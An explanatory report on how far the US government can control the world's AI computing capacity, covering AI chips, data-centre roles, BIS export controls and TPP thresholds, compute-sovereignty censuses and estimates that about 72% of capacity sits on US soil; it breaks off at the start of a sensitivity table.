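# How much AI computing capacity the US government can control, and how export controls and cloud location shape that control

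## AI chips, data centres and export licences in brief

AI systems run on specialised processors, which companies install by the thousand in large buildings called data centres. A handful of firms design and make these processors, and many of the data centres are in the United States or belong to American companies. The US government can therefore influence who gets to use much of the world's AI computing capacity. Export controls let it ban chip sales abroad or attach conditions to them. Its ordinary authority over land and companies gives it some control over data centres at home and, less directly, over foreign sites that American firms run. How far these powers reach depends on the amount and location of computing capacity as well as on the law. According to *AI chips*, a regularly updated dataset from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended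 up in the United States and about 10% in China.

### What an AI accelerator does

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, which requires a huge number of small multiplications and additions. An accelerator performs many thousands of these at once, far more than an ordinary processor. Nvidia's GPUs, which originated as graphics chips, are the best-known accelerators. Others include Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium series and Huawei's Ascend.

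A single chip has far too little memory and speed for a large model. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to the company's specification. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 2,000 gigabytes if each parameter occupies 16 bits, so just storing the parameters would fill 25 H100s. If training the model takes 10²⁶ operations, one H100 running at its theoretical peak would need about 3,200 years. A hundred thousand H100s would need about twelve days at that peak, and a good deal longer in practice because chips never sustain it.

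Chips that train one model together also have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so companies put them in one place. The fast links between H100s carry 900 gigabytes a second, against 128 for the standard connection to the rest of the machine, and a chip sits idle while it waits for data. Builders pack eight chips into a server, or 72 into a rack with Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, and join the racks with a fast network. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. Running a finished model for customers depends less on keeping chips together, because separate requests can go to separate machines, even in different countries.

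AI data centres house the chips along with ordinary processors, network switches, storage, cooling plant and power equipment. A current accelerator draws around 1,000 watts, so a hundred thousand of them need about 100 megawatts before cooling. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Stargate Abilene, a site for the AI developer OpenAI, is planned to require enough electricity for the population of Seattle, more land than 450 football pitches, and $32 billion. Nobody can hide a site this large or move it quickly. Analysts estimate the number of chips at some sites partly from satellite images.

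### Counting chips: the H100-equivalent and TPP

AI chips differ so much in power that analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents instead of counting chips. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) converts chips by comparing the peak number of operations each can perform per second on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than longer numbers but quicker to multiply. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion. Google's old TPU v3 performs 123 trillion, so it counts as 0.06 of an H100. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100, so the estimated one million at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, amount to some 670,000 H100-equivalents. The same dataset assumes 1,500 to 1,600 trillion for Huawei's Ascend 910C, or roughly 0.8 of an H100. Huawei has published no 8-bit figure, so the analysts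 doubled the chip's 16-bit rating.

H100-equivalents do not account for memory or the links between chips, although both affect how well a chip runs a large model. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. The distortion can be considerable. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Comparisons in H100-equivalents between two countries that own different kinds of chip therefore deserve some caution.

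US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), to decide which chips are powerful enough to control. The formula, as set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Such a step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts it as two operations, hence the 2. If a chip contains several processing units, their values add up.

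Working this out for an H100 takes some care, because the advertised speed is too high for the purpose. Nvidia quotes 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping some of the zeros in the data. A footnote in the datasheet from NVIDIA halves it for ordinary use, and the US rule counts only the ordinary ("dense") speed. That leaves about 989 trillion operations, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulate steps:

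2 × 495 × 16 ≈ 15,800

At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast and the numbers are half as long, so the score is the same. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, so without multiplying by the bit length, a manufacturer could change a chip's rating by quoting a different number format. Where the formats do give different results, the highest counts. The main threshold in the 2025 text is 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score.

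### From design to server rack

Like the other large American chip designers, Nvidia works out the physical layout of its chips, including the H100. This takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS. Nvidia has no factory for such chips, so it sends the design files to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds the circuits on silicon discs 30 centimetres across. Each H100 contains 80 billion transistors. To draw features that small, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

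Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. TSMC then mounts the memory stacks and the processor side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). The processor leaves the fabrication line about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging takes place about 8 weeks before shipping. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro, or the large cloud firms, build the chips into servers, which then go to a data centre.

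Almost every leading AI chip follows this route, whichever company designed it. The main exception is Huawei's Ascend line, which made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025. Huawei developed a separate manufacturing chain for these chips after US controls restricted its access to TSMC.

Several governments can therefore interrupt the supply, with different effects. If the Netherlands refuses to export lithography machines, it limits what a factory can make in later years but not what it makes today. Taiwan could stop making processors, and South Korea could stop making much of the memory. The chip designers are in the United States, which also claims authority, through its foreign direct product rule, over goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. For example, Samsung shipped an estimated seven million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before a new round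 of US controls effectively closed the Chinese market to this product, which is made largely in Korea.

High-bandwidth memory and packaging are also more precise targets than processors. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of each, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. Most of that production went into phones, personal computers and other goods. Restricting advanced fabrication in general would affect all of these goods as well as AI, while restricting high-bandwidth memory would affect little besides AI, and neither measure would affect chips already installed.

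### The parties to a data centre

Control over chips becomes more complicated once they are installed, because one company seldom fills every role in a data centre. The land and the chips may have different owners. The operator runs the site or sells cloud services from it. The user is whoever runs computing work on the chips, often as a paying customer of the operator. The host state is the country where the data centre is located.

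A data centre's location, landowner, chip owner, operator and user can each involve a different country. For example, a data centre in Malaysia could be on land owned by a Singaporean property fund. A Japanese leasing company could own the chips, an American cloud company could operate the site, and a French AI developer could rent the capacity to train a model.

| Party | In the invented example | What this party can do |
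|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Singaporean property fund | End the lease |
| Chip owner | Japanese leasing company | Sell, move or repossess the hardware |
| Operator | American cloud company | Accept or refuse customers, suspend accounts |
| User | French AI developer | Choose what to compute and keep the resulting model |
| Host state | Malaysia | Inspect, tax or close the site under its own law |

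The US government has a direct legal tie to only one of the five parties, the American operator. It would lose that tie if a Malaysian company took over the operation. The chips might still fall under US export law, however, because they are of American design, and that connection remains whichever of the parties changes.

Real arrangements often involve several companies with overlapping roles. Amazon supplies the chips at New Carlisle, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses them. Nvidia sells chips to cloud companies and then rents some of them back for its own cloud service.

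A similar split between company and territory exists across the industry. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which ones each country's companies supply and which ones its territory hosts. Swiss companies supply nine elements and Switzerland hosts one, whereas Vietnamese companies supply one and Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of connection alone establishes government control.

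### BIS, licences and country groups

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, is the most important US agency for chips. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which it keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. BIS can require a licence to export these items from the United States, "reexport" them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them to a new user or use within a foreign country. A server that was lawfully exported can therefore need a new licence when its owner resells it.

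BIS can also act quickly because the 2018 Act exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments. It often puts a rule into force first and revises it afterwards. When companies asked for more time, BIS defended this practice in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile the equipment the rule was meant to keep from them. This speed creates uncertainty for anyone planning a data centre abroad, since the terms can change between order and delivery.

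An export licence is case-by-case permission to send a controlled item to a given country or buyer, or for a given use. To find out whether an export needs one, the exporter first looks up the item on the control list, which also gives the reason for control, such as national security or regional stability. For many goods, the next step is the Commerce Country Chart, a table with a row for each country and a column for each reason, where a cross means the export needs a licence. For AI chips, BIS mostly specifies the destinations that require a licence by country group instead of using the chart. Some shipments that would otherwise need a licence qualify for a standing exception.

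An applicant who wants to export advanced AI chips has to submit a purchase order and state the shipment's total TPP (about 158 million for 10,000 H100s). BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity on the order. The outcome depends heavily on which review policy applies. Officials grant the licence under a presumption of approval unless they find a reason against it, and refuse it under a presumption of denial unless they find a reason to grant it. Case-by-case review has no stated leaning either way. BIS can also attach conditions to a licence that regulate what happens to the chips after the sale.

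Many export rules refer to lists called country groups. Group A contains members of the international export-control arrangements, most of them American allies. The group that comes up most often for AI chips is Country Group D:5, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* labels "U.S. Arms Embargoed Countries". It includes China, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Venezuela. BIS copies the members from the State Department's list of arms embargoes, and where the two lists disagree, the State Department's prevails. A decision about selling weapons to a country can therefore change how export rules treat its data centres. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules usually name it separately.

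The licence requirement for advanced chips also applies outside these countries, to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. A supplier therefore needs a licence to provide these chips to a Shenzhen company's Singapore subsidiary, just as it does to provide them to the parent.

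## What it means for a government to control computing capacity

A government controls computing capacity to the extent that it can determine who uses the chips, or for what, even against the wishes of the companies that own or run them. A licence requirement allows the US government to block a sale, but once the chips are running in a foreign data centre, it may not know who is using them and may have no way to make the user stop. People who claim that Washington "controls" some share of the world's AI chips often don't distinguish between blocking a sale and controlling use.

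### Five powers

Control in this sense consists of five powers:

1. Refusing new chips to a buyer or a site
2. Attaching conditions to the chips it lets through, such as a ban on certain customers
3. Seeing who uses the chips and what they compute
4. Stopping a use, by cutting off one customer or closing the whole site
5. Taking the capacity over, by seizing the hardware or making the operator run the government's own work

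A government can have some of these powers without the others. For example, it can attach conditions to a sale but have little idea whether the buyer follows them. A BIS rule from January, printed in the Federal Register (2026), addresses this for certain advanced chips by requiring checks in advance. The company receiving the chips has to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely. An independent laboratory tests every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the applicant supplies a list of remote users with ties to China, Russia and six other destinations. Officials therefore learn some customers' names, but not what those customers compute.

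Stopping someone from using computing capacity is also much easier than taking that capacity over. An operator can suspend a customer's account in minutes. A government that wanted to run a cluster of a hundred thousand chips for its own purposes would need the site's power, cooling, network and staff as well as the chips. If the cluster were abroad, the government could hardly get these without the host state's help.

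### Installed chips and new deliveries

Refusing chips and attaching conditions mainly affect the flow of new chips delivered in a given period. The other three powers apply to the stock of chips already installed.

Control over the flow of new chips matters a lot while capacity is growing fast. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found, about 62% of today's stock (1 − 1/2.6) is less than a year old, ignoring retired chips. If a company owned 10% of the world's capacity and could buy no more for a year, its share would fall below 4%, but it could still train models on the chips it already had.

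The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has mostly left existing chips alone. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026), which confirmed the headquarters rule, BIS also told "bona fide" data-centre operators that, until further notice, they need not stop using or servicing the chips they have. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, this covers even chips that arrived without a valid licence.

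The November 2026 remote-access rule goes further by requiring a licence for advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing capacity to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The threshold is a total TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies if an installed cluster later switches to such customers, even when the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

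That threat uses the flow of new chips to influence the stock already installed. It should work well on an operator that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but poorly on one that has all the chips it wants or can buy from Huawei. The rule's legal footing may also matter, because Morrison Foerster says several of BIS's assertions about whether earlier deployments were lawful are contestable.

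### Territory, nationality and the origin of the chip

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may claim jurisdiction, the authority to make and apply rules. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes the two that matter most for data centres. Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over conduct on its territory or with substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it has authority over its citizens and companies even when they act abroad.

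Territorial authority is easier to enforce because the state's inspectors, courts and police can reach the data centre. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins note in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) that Norway requires data-centre operators to register and report basic details of their capabilities and workloads. They add that a host country could also require an audit of a model's code and data before anyone may train it there. Enforcing laws on infrastructure abroad is harder, and other states may object.

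The nationality principle makes the operator's home country important. Richardson and colleagues suggest that a government could use its data-centre companies abroad to keep records, check what AI developers report about their computing, and enforce rules. American companies account for nearly half, by investment value, of the 775 foreign projects in their dataset. The US already uses this kind of authority to obtain data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, its law enforcement agencies can get a warrant for data that an American company holds, wherever the company stores it. The blog essay *Sovereign Compute* recounts that Microsoft France admitted under oath at a French Senate hearing in June 2025 that it could not guarantee that data in France would stay out of reach of the US authorities. But a warrant for stored data does not let an agency monitor a cluster continuously or order the operator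 to stop running it.

US export law also relies on the chip's origin, which does not fit neatly under either principle. A Japanese company that resells an Nvidia server to a Brazilian company may need permission from the US government, even though no American takes part in the sale.

The November rule combines all these links. It adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). A Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia would therefore need a licence for the same servers that an American-owned one next door could import without one. BIS apparently treats its power over American companies as a partial substitute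 for a licence.

### From legal claim to actual control

Two or three governments can claim authority over the same data centre. According to Richardson and colleagues, a government's ability to act on its claim depends on its power to enforce it, the cooperation of companies and existing international agreements. Physical action, such as entering the building or removing servers, usually depends on the host state's consent.

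The June 2026 model directive shows how much the government can achieve when a company cooperates. The directive covered AI models, not chips, but it too worked through an American company with customers around the world. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without a general rule. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). By the next day, to be sure of complying, the company had shut off both models for all its customers, including Americans (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

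The legal basis for the order was doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter cited a provision on military-intelligence uses by users from a limited set of countries, but restricted all foreign nationals and named no such use. It also suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have invoked an exception for widely distributed software. The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, so Washington had actual control for eighteen days on a weak legal claim. A foreign company without Anthropic's staff, assets and future in the United States would have had much less reason to obey.

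Washington can try to win a host state's cooperation with rewards or penalties. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that the United Arab Emirates excluded Chinese technology in exchange for access to Nvidia and Microsoft products. The November rule relies on penalties. BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. BIS probably needs such warnings because it cannot police foreign data centres by itself.

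### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Other governments ask how much of their computing capacity is free of foreign control. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides this "compute sovereignty" into three levels: how much AI computing capacity a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the vendors that supply the chips.

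Their evidence comes from censuses of cloud regions. A cloud region is a group of connected data centres in one area, and customers who rent chips choose which region to use. For the first census, Lehdonvirta and colleagues searched the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in October 2023 and recorded which of five Nvidia chips each region offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips.

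China had 27 such regions and the United States 22, but the American ones had better hardware. Eight US regions and one in the Netherlands offered the H100, then the most powerful chip available, but no Chinese region did. The researchers used the term "Compute North" for the United States, China and 15 other countries that had chips suited to training models. "Compute South" was their term for another 13 countries that had only the older V100 and were better equipped for running finished models. They called the rest of the world a "Compute Desert".

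For the second census, the team added three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. The nine companies now covered represent about 70% of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the census found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI accelerators. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware suitable for training.

The US share depends heavily on whether it is measured by location, operator or chip supplier. Only 26 of the 132 regions, or 20%, were in the United States. American companies operated 87 of them, or 66%, against 39 for Chinese companies and 6 for European ones, according to The Decoder. US chipmakers supplied over 95% of the accelerators, according to *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary of the study by the data-visualisation site Voronoi. Fewer countries count as sovereign at each successive level. Thirty-three host accelerators,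 but only the United States, China and a handful of European countries also have domestic companies among the providers running them, and only the United States and China have domestic chip suppliers as well.

Each level gives a government different powers. A government with a data centre on its own soil can in principle hold all five. Authority over the provider lets a government impose conditions, obtain records and cut off customers. Authority over the chip vendor mainly lets it refuse new deliveries or attach conditions to them. The 95% figure therefore indicates how widely Washington could interrupt expansion and replacement, not what share of the world's AI chips it could switch off.

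### What the three levels leave out

The censuses count regions, so a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. None of the ten experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed would or could say how many chips the regions had, though they generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type. China had more regions with Nvidia chips than the United States in the 2023 count, but Epoch AI's data suggest that the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. The OECD, which continues the project with automated queries and smaller geographical units, acknowledges that its data also show only which chips are available, not how many.

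The censuses cover only public clouds, so they also omit clusters that companies and governments build for themselves. For example, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke in early 2024 of investing in 340,000 H100s and A100s, and LUMI, a European public supercomputer in Finland, has 11,912 chips from the American firm AMD.

The three levels also leave out the customer and the software, and more capacity data would not fix that. A Chinese developer may be the main user of a region that counts as Malaysian by location and American by provider. The provider also runs the region through its "control plane", the software that starts, moves and shuts down customers' machines, and it may do so from another country. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026) cites SecNumCloud, a French certification scheme that accounts for this by aiming to protect sensitive data against foreign laws with extraterritorial reach,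 which local storage alone cannot do. Encryption helps if the customer keeps the keys, because the provider then cannot hand over readable data, but it does not stop the provider from closing the account.

Finally, chip vendors depend on suppliers of their own. Liu and Turobov reviewed 117 policy documents and found no mention of a third of their supply-chain elements. A country could meet all three Oxford criteria and still rely on foreign memory chips or lithography machines.

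### Five cases

The table applies the five powers to five kinds of data centre. The entries describe what Washington could plausibly do in December 2026, which is sometimes less than US law would permit.

| Case | Refuse new chips | Attach conditions | See use | Stop use | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft site in Europe | Yes, by export rule | Yes, by export rule or order to Microsoft | Partly, through Microsoft's records | Probably, by order to Microsoft | Only with the host state's consent |
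| Gulf company's site with licensed Nvidia chips | Yes, by denying licences | Yes, in the licence | As far as the licence requires reports | Indirectly, by withholding further chips | Only with the host state's consent |
| European firm's installed Nvidia cluster | Yes, by new export rule | On new chips, or if the installed ones change use or user | Only through the firm or its government | Indirectly, by withholding further chips | Only with the host state's consent |
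| Diverted Nvidia chips in China | Partly, by catching smugglers | No | Little, through investigations | No | No |
| Huawei cluster in China | Indirectly, by restricting memory and chipmaking equipment | No | Little, through outside observation | No | No |

Of the foreign cases, Washington has the most control over Microsoft's European site, because it can give orders to the operator. Microsoft could lock a customer out through its control plane without anyone entering the building. The host government could give Microsoft's local subsidiary a conflicting order, and the company would then have to break one country's law or the other's. This is why the table has "probably" under stopping use. BIS currently requires no licence for most sales of AI chips to Europe, but it could introduce a requirement with immediate effect.

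Washington cannot give orders to the Gulf company as an operator, so it relies on the export licence, to which it can attach demanding conditions. In October 2024, for example, BIS opened its "validated end-user" programme to foreign data centres, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Sites that met strict physical and cyber security standards could receive chips under a general authorisation instead of applying for each shipment. This leverage lasts as long as the company wants more chips. If the company broke the conditions after its last delivery, BIS could penalise it but would need the host government's help to shut the site down.

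The European firm's cluster is subject to fewer restrictions because the firm bought its chips without a licence and made no promises. US law still applies to the hardware, so selling it could require permission, and under the November rule, so could renting a large part of it to Chinese companies. As long as the firm does neither, Washington can do little except threaten its future supply. That threat may have some effect, since many supposedly independent projects rely on American suppliers. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index from a Washington think tank, finds that more than three-fifths of the national AI projects it tracks disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve a US company.

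The gap between the US government's legal claim and its actual control is widest for the diverted chips. Under US law, nobody may sell, move or service them without permission, but their owner is in China, and the Chinese government has no reason to help enforce the law. One expert in the Oxford interviews thought such chips probably go into private clusters, because a public cloud provider that openly offered them would risk its legitimate business with Nvidia. The US government can prosecute the smugglers and their suppliers outside China, but it cannot stop the chips from running unless they contain a way to disable them remotely.

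The Huawei cluster's location, operator and chip vendor are all Chinese. The foreign direct product rule may still give Washington a legal claim if Huawei's manufacturers used American technology or equipment, but that claim is no easier to enforce than the one on smuggled Nvidia chips. Washington can still restrict the inputs for Huawei's next chips, but it shares that power with the Netherlands for lithography machines and with South Korea for memory.

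## How much capacity exists and what share lies within US reach

In December 2026 the world's AI chips had a combined capacity of roughly 35 to 50 million H100-equivalents. About 72% of it was in the United States. American companies probably ran about 9% more in other countries, and companies of other nationalities ran a further 9%, mostly on American chips. The remaining 10% was in China. These are all estimates, because chip companies do not consistently disclose what they sell, and the two 9% figures are much less certain than the 72%.

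### The world total and its growth

The world had around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In January, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* had put the total at more than 15 million, with a power demand of over 10 gigawatts.

These totals are based on sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips of each model the largest designers have delivered, then converts them to H100-equivalents. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia, which reports its computing revenue and has disclosed shipments for two generations of chips, and least certain for Amazon. Most of the 90% confidence intervals run from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times it. Nvidia's can be narrower. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 422,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2023, with a range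 of 356,000 to 501,000.

The count covers only chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It includes chips that have been delivered but not yet switched on, and it does not subtract retired chips. Retirements make little difference for now because most of the chips are new. The roughly 3.6 million H100s and H200s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024 make up at most a tenth of today's capacity.

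Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions to AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. They grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 first sold in large numbers. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and buyers may simply have been waiting for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Google's supply shows no sign of slowing. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI counts these as 2 million H100-equivalents, which is twice the previous quarter's figure and a tenth of the world total it reported in May.

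The 20 million figure can only be updated roughly because its date is uncertain. In April Epoch AI had not yet finalised its first-quarter data, so the May figure may describe the end of 2025. If so, 2.6-fold yearly growth gives about 48 million by early December. If the figure describes May itself, the result is about 34 million. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three in* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July more than 60 very large AI data centres had a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or some 27% of the world's deployed total. As a rough check, dividing 12 million by 0.27 gives about 44 million, although some of those sites were still under construction.

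If world capacity is 40 million H100-equivalents, a convenient middle value, one percentage point is 400,000. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, with about 670,000, would be less than 2% of the total.

### Where the chips went

Customs records are the best available guide to where AI chips are located. Almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so most of them generate an export record when they leave. Epoch AI uses customs data to estimate where the chips end up, and adds the chips that China makes for itself. Its *Geopolitics of AI* gives shares of 72% for the United States, about 10% for China and 18% for everyone else.

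The US share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that the United States took 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026. If the 72% US share of total capacity includes deliveries up to the middle of 2026, and total capacity grew at its usual annual rate of 2.6-fold, the US share was about 68% at the end of 2025. It will reach about 74% at the end of 2026 if the second half of the year resembles the first.

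China's share of the world's AI capacity depends heavily on whether one counts chips or computing power. 何 gives China about 18% of the world's AI chips, nearly twice its share of computing power. Its share of chips is higher because Chinese buyers have relied on weaker models, such as the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit within US export limits. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 963,000 H20s in 2024, but together they had the capacity of only 144,000 H100s.

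Company accounts would be a poor substitute for customs records, because the subsidiary that invoices for servers may not be anywhere near them. seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026), a digest of a Financial Times article, notes that $104 billion of Nvidia's 2025 revenue went through its Singapore subsidiary.

Two countries' customs records can also differ widely on the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a pattern Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Relying on the Malaysian records alone would place about $3 billion of hardware in the wrong country. Chips that cross a border without paperwork appear in neither country's records, and customs forms cannot show who will be using the chips a year later.

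### Who owns them

Epoch AI also estimates who owns the world's AI chips. Its analysts start from the sales totals and allocate the chips using company disclosures, capital spending, outside estimates and research on the largest data centres, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

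This 71% is close to the 72% on US soil by coincidence. The hyperscalers keep some of their chips abroad, and other companies, such as the AI developer xAI, own chips in the United States. If the hyperscalers kept a tenth of their chips abroad, for instance, they would own 64 percentage points of the 72% on US soil, and others would own the remaining 8.

Chinese customers owned just over 5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, about half the customs-based figure of 10%. Much of the difference is smuggling, because the ownership estimate excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then. That was about 3% of the world's stock, so including it raises China's share to 8% or a little more. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million. With smuggled chips included, China's share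 could therefore be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, a range that includes the customs-based figure.

Data on who owns AI chips are useful for judging US control because they identify the companies to which Washington would have to give orders. Five of these companies now hold over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The data do not show who uses the chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier AI developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models.

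### An older count and a broader one

In May 2025 Epoch AI published a dataset of AI clusters in which the United States had about 75% of the computing performance and China about 15%. People still quote these shares, which are out of date. Researchers compiled the dataset cluster by cluster from public reports and rated how certain each entry was. For example, they rated a rumoured $200 billion Meta campus "Unlikely".

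The list covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025, and it included only clusters that someone had disclosed or discovered. The Federal Reserve (2026) advises treating the Chinese data as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

The customs data put China's share at 10%, below the list's 15%, although the true share should be above 15% if the list undercounted China. Most of this difference is probably due to timing. At 2.6-fold growth, more than two-thirds of the chips in service by mid-2026 arrived after March 2025, and most of those went to the United States. The list may also have missed a lot of American capacity, since it sampled so little of the world.

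The market-research firm Synergy has given a much lower US share, 54%, because its count of data-centre capacity includes ordinary servers for websites, storage and business software. These servers are less concentrated in the United States than AI chips are, so the 54% is a reasonable guide to cloud computing in general but too low for AI.

### Adding up what Washington can reach

None of these figures shows how much of the world's capacity the US government can reach by any route. The calculation below is this report's own, based on published figures, and neither Epoch AI nor anyone else has endorsed it. It counts each chip once, in the group over which the US government has the most control. For example, an Nvidia chip in a Microsoft data centre in Ireland counts as part of an American company's site abroad.

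The customs data supply the first two numbers, 72% on US soil and 10% in China. To divide the other 18%, one needs to know how much of it American companies run. The closest figure available is about 48%, the US share by investment value of the foreign projects that Richardson and colleagues examined. Applying it gives

0.48 × 18% ≈ 8.6%

for American-run sites abroad, and leaves 9.4% for sites that other companies run outside the United States and China. US territory and US operators together then account for about 81% of world capacity.

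Most of the 9.4% is also American chips. If they make up over 95% of it, as they do in the cloud regions that Hawkins and colleagues surveyed, only about half a percentage point runs on other chips. Some of the American chips needed a US licence when their owners bought them, and BIS could require one for the chips that replace the rest. Adding these chips brings the share that the US government can reach in some way to about 90%.

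At a world total of 40 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 9.4% is nearly 3.8 million, or more than five campuses the size of New Carlisle. If a few companies or governments pooled a good part of it, they could train very large models without an American operator.

### How much the inputs matter

The 48% is the least reliable number in the calculation. It measures investment, not chips, and data centres that cost the same can hold very different amounts of AI hardware. Cloud data suggest it may be too low. In the second Oxford census, American companies ran at least 61 of the 106 cloud regions with accelerators outside the United States, or 58%, and their share would be higher if regions in China were excluded. But the census left out the private clusters of foreign companies and governments, and including them would lower the share. A range of 35% to 65% seems reasonable.

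A range of 68% to 78% for the share on US soil covers the values implied by the customs data, from the estimated share of the stock at the end of 2025 to the share of new deliveries in early 2026. China's share could plausibly be between 7% and 15%, where the upper end allows for more smuggling than Epoch AI's median estimate. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is only about a million H100-equivalents if the chips were all H100s and the figure includes cooling and other overheads, but more than three million if they were all Blackwell chips and the figure covers the chips alone.

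To see how these ranges affect the result, let *u* be the share on US soil, *c* China's share and *s* the part of the rest that American companies run. The share on US soil or under a US operator is then

*u* + *s*(1 − *u* − *c*)

The table changes one input at a time and then combines the least and most favourable values.

| Input | Central value | Range tested | On US soil or US-run |
|---|---|---|---|
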